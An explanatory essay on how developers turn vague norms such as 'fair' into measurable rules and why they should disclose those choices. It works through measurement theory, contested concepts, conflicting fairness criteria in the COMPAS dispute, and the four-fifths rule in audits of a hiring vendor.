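# Disclosing how an AI system's developers interpreted an ambiguous norm

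## How an ambiguous norm becomes a measurable rule

Legislators, regulators and companies require artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be fair, safe, unbiased or neutral. People can measure each of these properties in several reasonable ways, and a system that passes on one measure can fail on another. Anyone who says a system complies has therefore chosen a measure, whether or not they mention it. Disclosing an interpretation means telling others which measure was chosen.

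A software vendor might claim that its hiring tool, which reads job applications and recommends some applicants for interview, is fair. Nobody can test that claim without knowing which groups to compare, which event counts as good treatment (a recommendation, an interview or a job), which records to use, what to calculate from them, and what threshold separates a pass from a fail.

An invented example shows how these decisions can change a test's result. A hundred men and a hundred women apply for a job, and the tool recommends 40 of the men and 34 of the women. A tester who compares those rates finds women six percentage points behind, so the tool fails if the threshold is five points and passes if it is ten. A second tester compares only the applicants who could do the job well, 50 men and 40 women. The tool recommends 36 of those men (72%) and 30 of those women (75%), so by this measure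 women are slightly ahead.

The colleague also needed a way to measure who could do the job well. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, describes a hiring tool that measures "employee quality" by average salary over the past three years. Where employers have paid women less, such a tool rates women as worse employees, so the old pay gap affects new hiring decisions.

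A *norm* is a requirement in ordinary or legal words, such as "must not discriminate". A *conception* is one worked-out understanding of the norm's key word, such as fairness understood as equal chances for equally qualified people. An *operationalization* is the measurable rule that stands in for a conception, including its data, formula, comparison and threshold. A conception and its operationalization together make up an *interpretation*. The vendor's sentence is a *claim*. A compliance claim is that the tool meets a legal or policy requirement, and a safety claim is that the risk of some harm is absent, low or acceptable.

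### From a word to a score

Political scientists faced this problem long before AI developers did, because they have to measure things like democracy and ideology. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, describe four levels. The top level is the background concept, which covers all the meanings people attach to a word. Researchers narrow it to a systematized concept, an explicit definition for their purpose. They then use that definition to build an instrument, which is any systematic procedure for scoring cases. The fourth level is the scores that the instrument produces. For the hiring tool, the levels might look like this:

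| Level | Term used here | The hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The key word of the norm | Everything people mean by "fair" in hiring |
| Systematized concept | Conception | Equally qualified men and women have the same chance of a recommendation |
| Instrument | Operationalization | Last year's applications, supervisors' ratings as the record of who was qualified, the difference between two rates |
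| Scores | Result | 72% and 75% |

A political scientist can stop at the score, but a vendor with a norm to meet also has to set a threshold for deciding whether its system complies.

Adcock and Collier want researchers to keep disputes about concepts separate from disputes about measurement. For example, someone might object to a score of 5 out of 10 for Mexican democracy before 2000. The objection could be that the scale fails to capture the researcher's definition of democracy, or that the definition leaves out part of what democracy involves. A better scale would address only the first objection.

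*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Its running example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator first chooses the groups, perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The evaluator then lists observable signs, drawn from research on language: equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The amount of demeaning text in an output is the number of these signs it contains. These steps only define what is being measured, so a person with no technical training can join the argument. A disabled reader might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". After the definition is settled, the evaluator decides who will count the signs (linguists, members of the groups, paid crowdworkers), writes their instructions and collects a sample of outputs.

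According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often skip the middle step and go straight from the word to the instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only a high-level definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalization about a group is a stereotype. A low score on such a test is hard to interpret because nobody can tell which conception of a stereotype it reflects.

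### Fairness formulas and values

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, had earlier applied measurement theory to computational systems in general. They start with something easy, a person's height. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

If the errors aren't consistently too high or too low, the average of many readings approaches h. But more readings can't settle what to measure. The measurer has to decide beforehand whether h includes shoes or hair, and whether sitting height is the better quantity for someone who uses a wheelchair.

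When a quantity is harder to measure, the method chosen can measure the wrong thing entirely. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a rolling one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. Jacobs and Wallach trace many of the harms in the fairness literature to such mismatches, including those caused by US healthcare models that used the cost of past care to represent patients' needs.

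Unlike the Universal Credit case, where nobody disagreed about what a month's income is, disputes over fairness formulas are often about values, Jacobs and Wallach argue, even when they look like disputes over calculation. Their example is the debate between individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, and group fairness, which requires similar treatment for different groups. A system can satisfy a group formula and still treat some members of the group badly. Whether that matters depends on how much weight individual experience should have, which cannot be determined mathematically. Jacobs and Wallach interpret the well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that US defendants will reoffend, in the same way. When experts argue about values in mathematical terms, the people the system affects have trouble seeing that anyone made a choice.

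Jacobs and Wallach add that values also enter into measurement. The past-salary example supports this, because an engineer who picks salary for convenience has made a decision about pay discrimination without meaning to. Jacobs calls such decisions hidden governance. An adequate disclosure therefore has to cover the operationalization as well as the conception.

A recent proposal makes the value choice visible inside the formula. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, split fairness into three parts: the harm or benefit at stake, the morally arbitrary factors that should make no difference to it, and the morally decisive factors that may. A system h is fair, on their definition, if

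Fʰ(· | s, d) = Fʰ(· | s′, d)

for every level d of the decisive factors and any two groups s and s′ that differ only in arbitrary ones. F is the distribution of the harm or benefit. In words, people who are alike in what matters should face the same prospects, whatever group they belong to.

In the invented hiring case, the definition can reproduce both testers' positions. The benefit is a recommendation, and the arbitrary factor is sex. If ability to do the job is the decisive factor, the definition requires equal rates among the qualified (and among the unqualified), which is close to what the colleague checked. If nothing counts as decisive, perhaps because the tester thinks that unequal schooling produced the difference in qualifications, the definition requires equal rates among all applicants. The testers disagree only about the choice of d, the decisive factor. Truong and colleagues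 acknowledge that their framework leaves that choice unresolved, but it does provide a place to record it.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and contestation

Words like "fair" and "safe" can be unclear in three ways, and each calls for a different response from a developer.

A word is ambiguous if it has distinct meanings, as "unbiased" does in AI. A statistician calls an estimate unbiased if its errors average out to zero, while an employment lawyer calls a system unbiased if it does not disadvantage a protected group. Suppose a system predicts salaries for equal numbers of men and women, and guesses £2,000 too high for every man and £2,000 too low for every woman. The statistician can call it unbiased because its average error is zero, but the lawyer would object that it disadvantages women. Developers can resolve the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend.

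Vagueness concerns borderline cases. Generative systems sometimes reproduce pieces of their training data word for word, which researchers call regurgitation. This raises privacy and copyright concerns. Sharing two words with a training document is plainly not regurgitation and reproducing a whole page plainly is, but the threshold between them is unclear. Wallach and colleagues ask whether 30 tokens (words or parts of words) are enough, or 50. No fact about the system settles this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the maximum height of a short man as a similar question that no inquiry could settle.

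Lawmakers make some vague words precise by setting a measurable threshold. A rule against driving on bald tyres leaves doubtful cases until the law fixes a minimum tread depth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* explains, and then almost every tyre is clearly bald or clearly not. According to the same entry, lawmakers leave other rules vague, such as the one against careless driving, because the conduct takes too many forms for any single measurable criterion to catch. A precise rule can miss cases in AI too. Under a 50-token limit on copying, a system could reproduce a haiku in full and still comply.

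Contested concepts are the hardest to turn into measurable rules. The philosopher Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that the proper use of some concepts "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses", and that these disputes are genuine and rest on respectable arguments. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best, and they keep trying to convert everyone else.

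Gallie listed conditions for a concept of this kind. The word must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank in different orders without absurdity, and it must be open to change as circumstances change. Each party must also know that others dispute its use of the word, and must defend its use against theirs. His examples included art, democracy and social justice. He thought people commonly described social justice in two rival ways, either as people receiving what they merit or as those who co-operate sharing the product so that all of them can live decently.

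Gallie considered the objection that the disputants are simply talking about different things, so that giving fast bowling and straight bowling separate names might end the argument. He answered it by adding two conditions. All parties must trace their idea back to a shared exemplar whose authority they accept, and their competition must plausibly help to keep that exemplar's achievement alive. He admitted that none of his live examples fitted every condition exactly. Jacobs and Wallach, who call fairness essentially contested, use the term more loosely, for a concept with several understandings that vary with context and sometimes conflict. Fairness in hiring may not pass Gallie's stricter test, since it is unclear what its exemplar would be, but the looser sense is enough to explain why new names do not end the argument over the hiring tool. The two testers could call their measures "equal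 selection" and "equal opportunity" and agree on every figure. They would still disagree about which measure decides whether the tool meets a norm that uses the word "fair", because the tool's approval, and perhaps its legality, depends on whether it counts as fair.

More data cannot settle such a dispute. Even if the vendor followed every applicant for ten years and learned without error who would have done the job well, so that the figures of 72% and 75%, and of 40% and 34%, were certain, the testers would still disagree. Gallie contrasted contested concepts, which have no accepted method for choosing between rival conceptions, with science, where rival hypotheses compete under broadly accepted methods and most theories eventually lose. Data can still change someone's mind about the facts a conception relies on, such as whether supervisors' ratings track good work, and that may lead them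 to drop the conception.

The word still has meaning even though people dispute its definition. In *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept*, the legal philosopher Waldron (2021) warns against hearing "essentially contested" as "very, very contested" and giving up on the concept. In his view, the long argument over the rule of law has enriched the idea. Some definitions can still be ruled out. For example, a vendor who called a hiring tool fair because it runs quickly would not be offering a rival conception of fairness.

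The boundaries between ambiguity, vagueness and contestedness are unsettled. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, and Gallie noted that a contested concept is ambiguous at first and vague throughout. "Fair" can be all three at once. A developer can largely resolve ambiguity and vagueness by specifying a meaning and drawing a line, but if the word is contested, people who understand the developer's statement perfectly may still reject it.

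### What disclosing an interpretation involves

Jacobs and Wallach describe two traditions for measuring a contested concept: people must either agree on a single understanding of it before anyone measures it, or only state which understanding their measure captures. Jacobs and Wallach prefer the second as more practical, since people will keep measuring fairness without agreeing on it, and they warn that results are hard to compare when people don't state their understanding. Wallach and colleagues go somewhat further and want every measurement to come with a clear description of the systematized concept, the instruments and the checks on validity.

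There are three degrees of disclosure. At the least, the vendor states its choice: "We call the tool fair because, on last year's applications, it recommended qualified men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other. We used supervisors' ratings to determine who was qualified." Readers can then check whether this is what they took "fair" to mean. Jacobs observes that people may expect anything from equal treatment to justice or dignity from a "fair" system, so many will find that the vendor's meaning differs from theirs.

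A vendor can also explain why it chose its formula, so that critics can respond to its reasoning as well as the formula itself. It might say that an employer's duty is to treat equally able people alike, and that equal selection rates would ignore a real difference between the two pools of applicants.

The vendor can also report results under the alternative measures, printing the 40% and 34% beside the 72% and 75%. Readers can then see whether the verdict depends on the choice of measure. If the tool passes on every serious conception, the dispute hardly matters for this tool. A vendor could publish these figures without defending its preferred measure, or do the reverse.

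Disclosing an interpretation differs from explaining a single decision. An applicant may learn that the tool rejected her because she lacked a certificate. That explanation may help her apply again, but she can't learn from it how the tool treats women as a group or what its makers mean by "fair".

Disclosing an interpretation also differs from publishing code. A hiring tool's code shows how an application becomes a score, but the fairness test is usually separate, with its own data and threshold, so a reader could study all of the code without finding the test. Developers can also disclose an interpretation without publishing the code. The full mathematics of COMPAS is not readily available, but its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Anyone who reads that definition can object that the police arrest some innocent people and miss some guilty ones.

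Disclosure also does not prove that the choice was right. If Gallie is correct, no proof would satisfy everyone in a dispute over a contested word, so a duty to provide one would be impossible to meet. A vendor can name a respectable conception and still measure it badly, because a bug drops one item from a total or because the ratings reflect a supervisor's prejudice. But an outsider who knows what the vendor meant to measure can look for such flaws.

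## Fairness criteria that cannot all be met at once

The two testers of the invented hiring tool compared selection rates and the treatment of qualified applicants. Researchers have proposed many other criteria. A tester can check the best-known ones with only a record of a tool's predictions and the actual outcomes.

Some notation helps. G is a person's group. Y is 1 if the person has the outcome that the tool tries to predict (being good at the job, committing another crime) and 0 if not. D is 1 if the tool selects or flags the person. Some tools produce a score S instead, and a user then picks a cutoff above which D is 1. Statisticians call Y = 1 "positive" even when the outcome is bad, so a false positive is a person whom the tool flags but who does not have the outcome. Each criterion requires one quantity to be the same in every group:

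| Criterion | What must be equal | In symbols | Hiring tool (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share of the group that the tool selects | P(D = 1 ∣ G) | 40%, 34% |
| Equal false positive rates (FPR) | Share selected among people without the outcome | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G) | 8%, 7% |
| Equal false negative rates (FNR) | Share passed over among people with the outcome | P(D = 0 ∣ Y = 1, G) | 28%, 25% |
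| Equal positive predictive value (PPV) | Share with the outcome among people selected | P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G) | 90%, 88% |
| Calibration | Share with the outcome among people with score s, for every s | P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, G) | No scores |

The hiring figures come from the same 200 applicants as before. Besides the qualified applicants already counted, the tool recommends 4 unqualified men and 4 unqualified women. At the five-point threshold, the tool fails only on selection rates.

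In the weaker version of calibration, the same share of people with a given score must have the outcome in each group. The stronger version also requires that share to equal the score, so that about 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses the weaker version.

Equal selection rates is the only criterion in the table that does not depend on Y. If two groups have different base rates (the share of a group that has the outcome), even a tool that predicted every outcome correctly would violate it. Chouldechova thinks the criterion suits hiring and university admissions but is hard to justify for predicting crime.

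### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire with no questions about race. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records. They used COMPAS's own definition of reoffending, a new arrest within two years. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", and the reporters treated everything above that as a prediction that the person would reoffend, because the developer's own guide said that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. These are the results, with the first two rows worked out from ProPublica's counts:

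| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score.

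Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, answered that the tool satisfied equal predictive value. *Response to ProPublica*, by Northpointe's successor Equivant, objects that ProPublica chose statistics that ignore the difference in base rates. Three other researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, replied that COMPAS was calibrated. Chouldechova confirmed all of these claims using ProPublica's data. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and it had equal predictive value at any cutoff of 4 or more. Its error rates were unequal across the whole range of cutoffs, including the higher one that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

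Both sides could be right because they divided the same number by different totals. COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 805 Black defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica divided 805 by all 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45%. Northpointe's criterion divides it by all 2,174 Black defendants with a medium or high score, which gives 37%. The same calculations for the 349 white defendants who had a medium or high score and did not reoffend give 23% and 41%. ProPublica's measure therefore shows a large gap to the disadvantage of Black defendants, while Northpointe's shows a small gap to the disadvantage of white defendants.

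The two calculations are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* attributes its false positive rate measure to ProPublica but defines it as the share of flagged people whom the tool flagged in error, which is the second calculation. A reader who applied that definition to ProPublica's counts would find almost no racial gap. A developer who discloses "equal false positive rates" should therefore also give the formula.

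The data also had problems. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake changed the predictive values but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction. Both sides also relied on arrest records, which miss many crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, every percentage in the table could be misleading.

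### Why the criteria conflict

The pattern in the COMPAS figures follows from arithmetic that applies to any tool, as well as to a judge who predicts without one. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN people have the outcome, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them:

true positives = (1 − FNR) × pN

PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, so the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV:

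false positives = (1 − FNR) × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome. N cancels, which leaves Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the first factor can differ between them, and it grows with the base rate. So the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

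Suppose a tool has a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30% in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 350 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 150 | 60 |
| PPV | 350/500 = 70% | 140/200 = 70% |
| FNR | 150/500 = 30% | 60/200 = 30% |
| FPR | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |

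A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

The developer could try to close this gap by lowering group A's false positive rate to 7.5% while keeping the PPV at 70%. By the identity, group A's false negative rate then rises to 82.5%, so the tool would miss most of that group's reoffenders. The tool could reach these rates by discarding three out of four of its flags in group A at random. Raising group B's false positive rate to 30% at the same PPV is impossible, because 240 wrong flags would have to come with 560 right ones and group B has only 200 reoffenders.

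The other way is to give up equal predictive value. If the tool had the same error rates for group B as for group A, it would flag 140 of group B's reoffenders and 240 of its other members, so the PPV for group B would fall to 37%. A judge would then need to know a flagged person's group to understand what the flag meant.

Chouldechova thinks giving up equal positive predictive value (PPV) may be the best choice in some cases. With COMPAS, matching the two groups' false positive rates at equal PPV would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%. Letting the PPVs differ a little allows many more combinations of error rates, some of which developers can reach by using a different cutoff for each group.

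A worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows the effect of separate cutoffs. A calibrated score covers two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a cutoff of 0.50 for everyone, the PPVs are close (73.1% and 68.5%), but the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cutoff to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and lowers its false negative rate from 52.6% to 26.6%, close to the first group's 28.2%. Its PPV, which is determined by the base rate and the two error rates, then drops to about 54%. Two people who both score 0.40 now get different results because they belong to different groups, which many people would call unfair in itself.

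Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group, in the stronger sense.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

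The last two conditions are versions of equal error rates for scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three only if perfect prediction is possible or the groups have equal base rates.

A short argument shows why. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it, the same in both groups. When a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

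p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

If y = 1 and x = 0, prediction is perfect and the equation holds for any p. Otherwise the equation becomes p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y), which only one value of p can satisfy, so both groups must have that base rate.

These results revived an older discussion. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers who studied educational and employment tests had already proposed several definitions of fairness and shown that they conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts this history and gives a more general result. When base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can meet at most one of three criteria: the same distribution of scores in both groups, equal error rates at every cutoff, and calibration in the weaker sense.

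Their main theorem is that whatever finite list of fairness criteria a tool satisfies, it violates some other criterion if the two groups' data differ at all, even if their base rates are equal. This is a reason to doubt a certificate that calls a tool fair because it passed every test on a list. But the theorem treats any remaining statistical difference between groups as unfairness, and the extra criterion may be one nobody has reason to care about.

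### How often approximate versions can be met

The theorems concern exact equality, which few people who test a tool would insist on. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score that nearly meets all three conditions must come close to perfect prediction or equal base rates. The tolerance determines how close, and a tolerance of several percentage points may be wide enough to cover the differences in base rates that occur in practice.

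In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used a grid of possible error rates and predictive values to count the combinations that keep false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values equal across groups within a given margin. The count rose from 3,640 with no margin to 199,314 with a margin of ten percentage points. With a margin of five points, they found many solutions as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points.

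They then used five real datasets, covering Ukrainian exam results, Portuguese students, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and US census data. These gave 32 combinations of a dataset, an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race. For each combination, they asked whether it was possible to select a given number of people, 30% of them wrongly, while keeping each group's FPR, FNR and PPV between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. This was possible for every number they tried in 15 combinations, for only some numbers in 14, and for none in three.

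Whether a list worked depended on more than the gap in base rates. Among Ukrainian students who took the German exam, the base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in urban ones, and no list worked. For long commutes in the US data, the base rates of racial groups differed by slightly more but were closer to 50%, and lists of up to 55% of the people worked.

These results establish less than the title suggests, because Bell and colleagues selected the lists with an optimization program that was given everyone's outcome in advance. They showed that fair lists exist, but a developer has to find one before the outcomes are known, and they acknowledge that finding a model that can do this remains an open problem. Still, the experiment is good evidence against the common assumption that a developer must choose one criterion and abandon the rest. The hiring tool is a small example, with base rates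 of 50% and 40% and passing results on the 0.8-to-1.2 test for FPR, FNR, PPV and selection rates.

Base rates can also change. A lender's rule, for example, may affect how many borrowers try to repay. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that when people respond to a classifier, equal error rates and equal predictive value can hold together, even if the groups start in very different circumstances. The identity still holds. A tool that makes some false positives can have the same FPR, FNR and PPV in both groups only if their base rates are equal, so the rule has to bring the base rates together.

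### Which criteria are criteria of fairness?

A conflict between two criteria is a problem for fairness only if fairness requires both. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) points out that the literature on trade-offs assumes calibration and equal false positive rates both capture something important, and argues against equal false positive rates. Green and Hu (2018), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, go further and say that it is "mistaking the map for the territory" to call a conflict between statistical criteria an impossibility of fairness.

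The most discussed argument is in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021), which lists eleven statistical criteria and argues that none, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for a fair prediction. The argument uses an algorithm that predicts coin flips from the known bias of each coin. In a version with simple numbers, there are two rooms of 20 people, each with a coin. In the first room, ten coins land heads 90% of the time and ten land heads 10% of the time. In the second room, the figures are 60% and 40%. The algorithm predicts heads for any coin biased towards heads, regardless of the room.

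On average, half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second, and the positive predictive values are 90% and 60%. Calibration holds, because a coin with a given bias has the same chance of landing heads in either room. No algorithm could predict better from the available information, and it is hard to see what the people in the second room could complain about. If the algorithm is fair, then fairness does not require equal error rates or equal predictive values.

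Hedden defends calibration on the ground that, without it, the same score would be different evidence for different groups. Other philosophers have challenged this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu (2025) observes that a score may be calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, but unless it is perfectly accurate it cannot be calibrated for every group to which people belong, so it never quite means the same thing for everyone. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration is unfair bias, and asks why algorithms should be different.

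Other philosophers defend some role for error rates. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness, but does not itself make a tool unfair. COMPAS made 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, against 349 and 461 among white defendants, so its errors were more often too severe for Black defendants and too lenient for white defendants. Babic and Johnson King (2025) interpret such a difference as a sign that someone cares less about one group than the other.

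Hellman's ratio can compare the counts of false positives and false negatives, or their rates. In the example with groups A and B, the two counts are equal within each group, so the ratio of counts is 1 in both. Hedden interprets the ratio as one of rates, which makes it 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. For COMPAS, the ratio appears to differ between groups on either version.

Hedden and Hellman disagree less than it may seem, because Hedden allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. In the coin example, the algorithm is given each coin's exact bias. The developers of a real tool have only questionnaires and arrest records, which may be less informative about one group than another, and a gap in error rates can reveal this. Lazar and Stone (2023) include this concern in their account, which holds that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group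 and its developers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others.

Hedden's argument is also about predictions, while many critics of COMPAS are concerned with how courts use them. Chouldechova shows how differences in error rates can lead to longer sentences for one group. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of anyone with a medium or high score. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is then 12 months times the difference in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who will not reoffend would serve an average of about 2.6 months more than white defendants who will not reoffend. If a high score led to help instead, such as drug treatment, the same error rates would have a different moral significance.

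Some conceptions of fairness do not require equality. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) note in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that a standard could instead require a model to perform well enough for every group, or give priority to the groups that are worse off. A tool with error rates of 4% for one group and 8% for another might meet the first standard but fail a test of equality.

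The theorems don't settle which of these views is correct, and Kleinberg and colleagues say they make no recommendation. The theorems also don't show that every tool is unfair, since a tool may satisfy the one criterion that matters, if there is one. They do show that "COMPAS treats Black and white defendants fairly" can be true on one criterion and false on another, even when all the calculations are correct. Such claims are likely to be common. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), the standard practice is still to choose one measure, calculate it on a test set and compare the result with a fixed threshold, such as the US guideline that one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of another's.

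## Choices that remain after a fairness criterion is named

Suppose the vendor of the invented hiring tool announces that it judges fairness by equal selection rates. The tool selects 40% of men and 34% of women, so it fails the five-point threshold. But the vendor could instead divide the women's rate by the men's, which gives 0.85, and the tool would pass the four-fifths guideline on the same criterion and data.

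The vendor also has to decide whether to test each job separately or all of them together, what to do about applicants who did not give their sex, and how to allow for chance. A reader cannot infer any of these decisions from the name of the criterion.

### The four-fifths rule

The guideline comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four US federal bodies adopted them in 1978, according to *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, by the law firm NT Lakis. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work. To apply the rule, a tester calculates an impact ratio for each group:

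impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, which means that the procedure disadvantages the group in practice, even if no one intended it. An employer can defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, so a low ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the employer broke the law.

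Comparing two groups' selection rates by ratio can make a disparity look larger or smaller than comparing them by difference. If an employer selects 2% of one group and 1.5% of another, the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails the four-fifths rule, although the rates are only half a point apart. If it selects 90% and 75%, the ratio is 0.83 and it passes, although it rejects the second group two and a half times as often as the first.

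With few applicants, a ratio can also fall below 0.8 by luck. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, follow EEOC guidance and require a second condition, that the gap be statistically significant. They calculate

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups together. The gap counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. If the groups really had equal prospects, chance would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in 20.

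Suppose an employer selects 60% of one group and 44% of another, a ratio of 0.73. With 50 applicants in each group, the z-score is 1.6 and the tester reports no adverse impact, but with 500 in each group it is 5.1 and the tester reports adverse impact. A tool is more likely to pass when the sample is small, so readers need to know the sample size as well as the result.

The rule's standing in US law is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage employers to take race into account. The federal Office of Personnel Management then removed references to them from its regulations, and the EEOC plans to rescind parts of them. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, but the commission had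 not yet issued one. Auditors also use the 0.8 threshold in other countries, where it has no legal force.

### One vendor, 1,746 jobs

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022. A single vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, so Bommasani and colleagues assume that employers reject nearly everyone else without reviewing their applications.

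Researchers at pymetrics had already published selection rates for all applications together, and had found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US law. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled the applications. Then they tested each position separately:

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all applications | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
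| Impact ratio of these rates | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| The same, corrected for multiple tests | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The pooled ratio for Black applicants is well above 0.8, but 25.9% of their applications went to the 82 positions in the last row. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications.

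A simple case shows how pooling can hide such gaps. Two jobs each have 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60% | 30% | 0.5, against B |
| Job 2 | 30% | 60% | 0.5, against A |
| Both jobs | 45% | 45% | 1.0 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule badly, and the gaps are far too large to be chance (z = 4.3). But they run in opposite directions, so they cancel out when the tester combines the jobs' results.

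Pooling two jobs can also produce a gap between groups that exists in neither job alone. Suppose job 1 selects 60% of each group's applicants and job 2 selects 20%. If 80 members of group A apply for job 1 and 20 for job 2, while group B does the reverse, the pooled selection rates are 52% for group A and 28% for group B. The impact ratio is then 0.54, although each job selects both groups at the same rate. So neither a vendor nor its critics can defend pooling as the cautious option.

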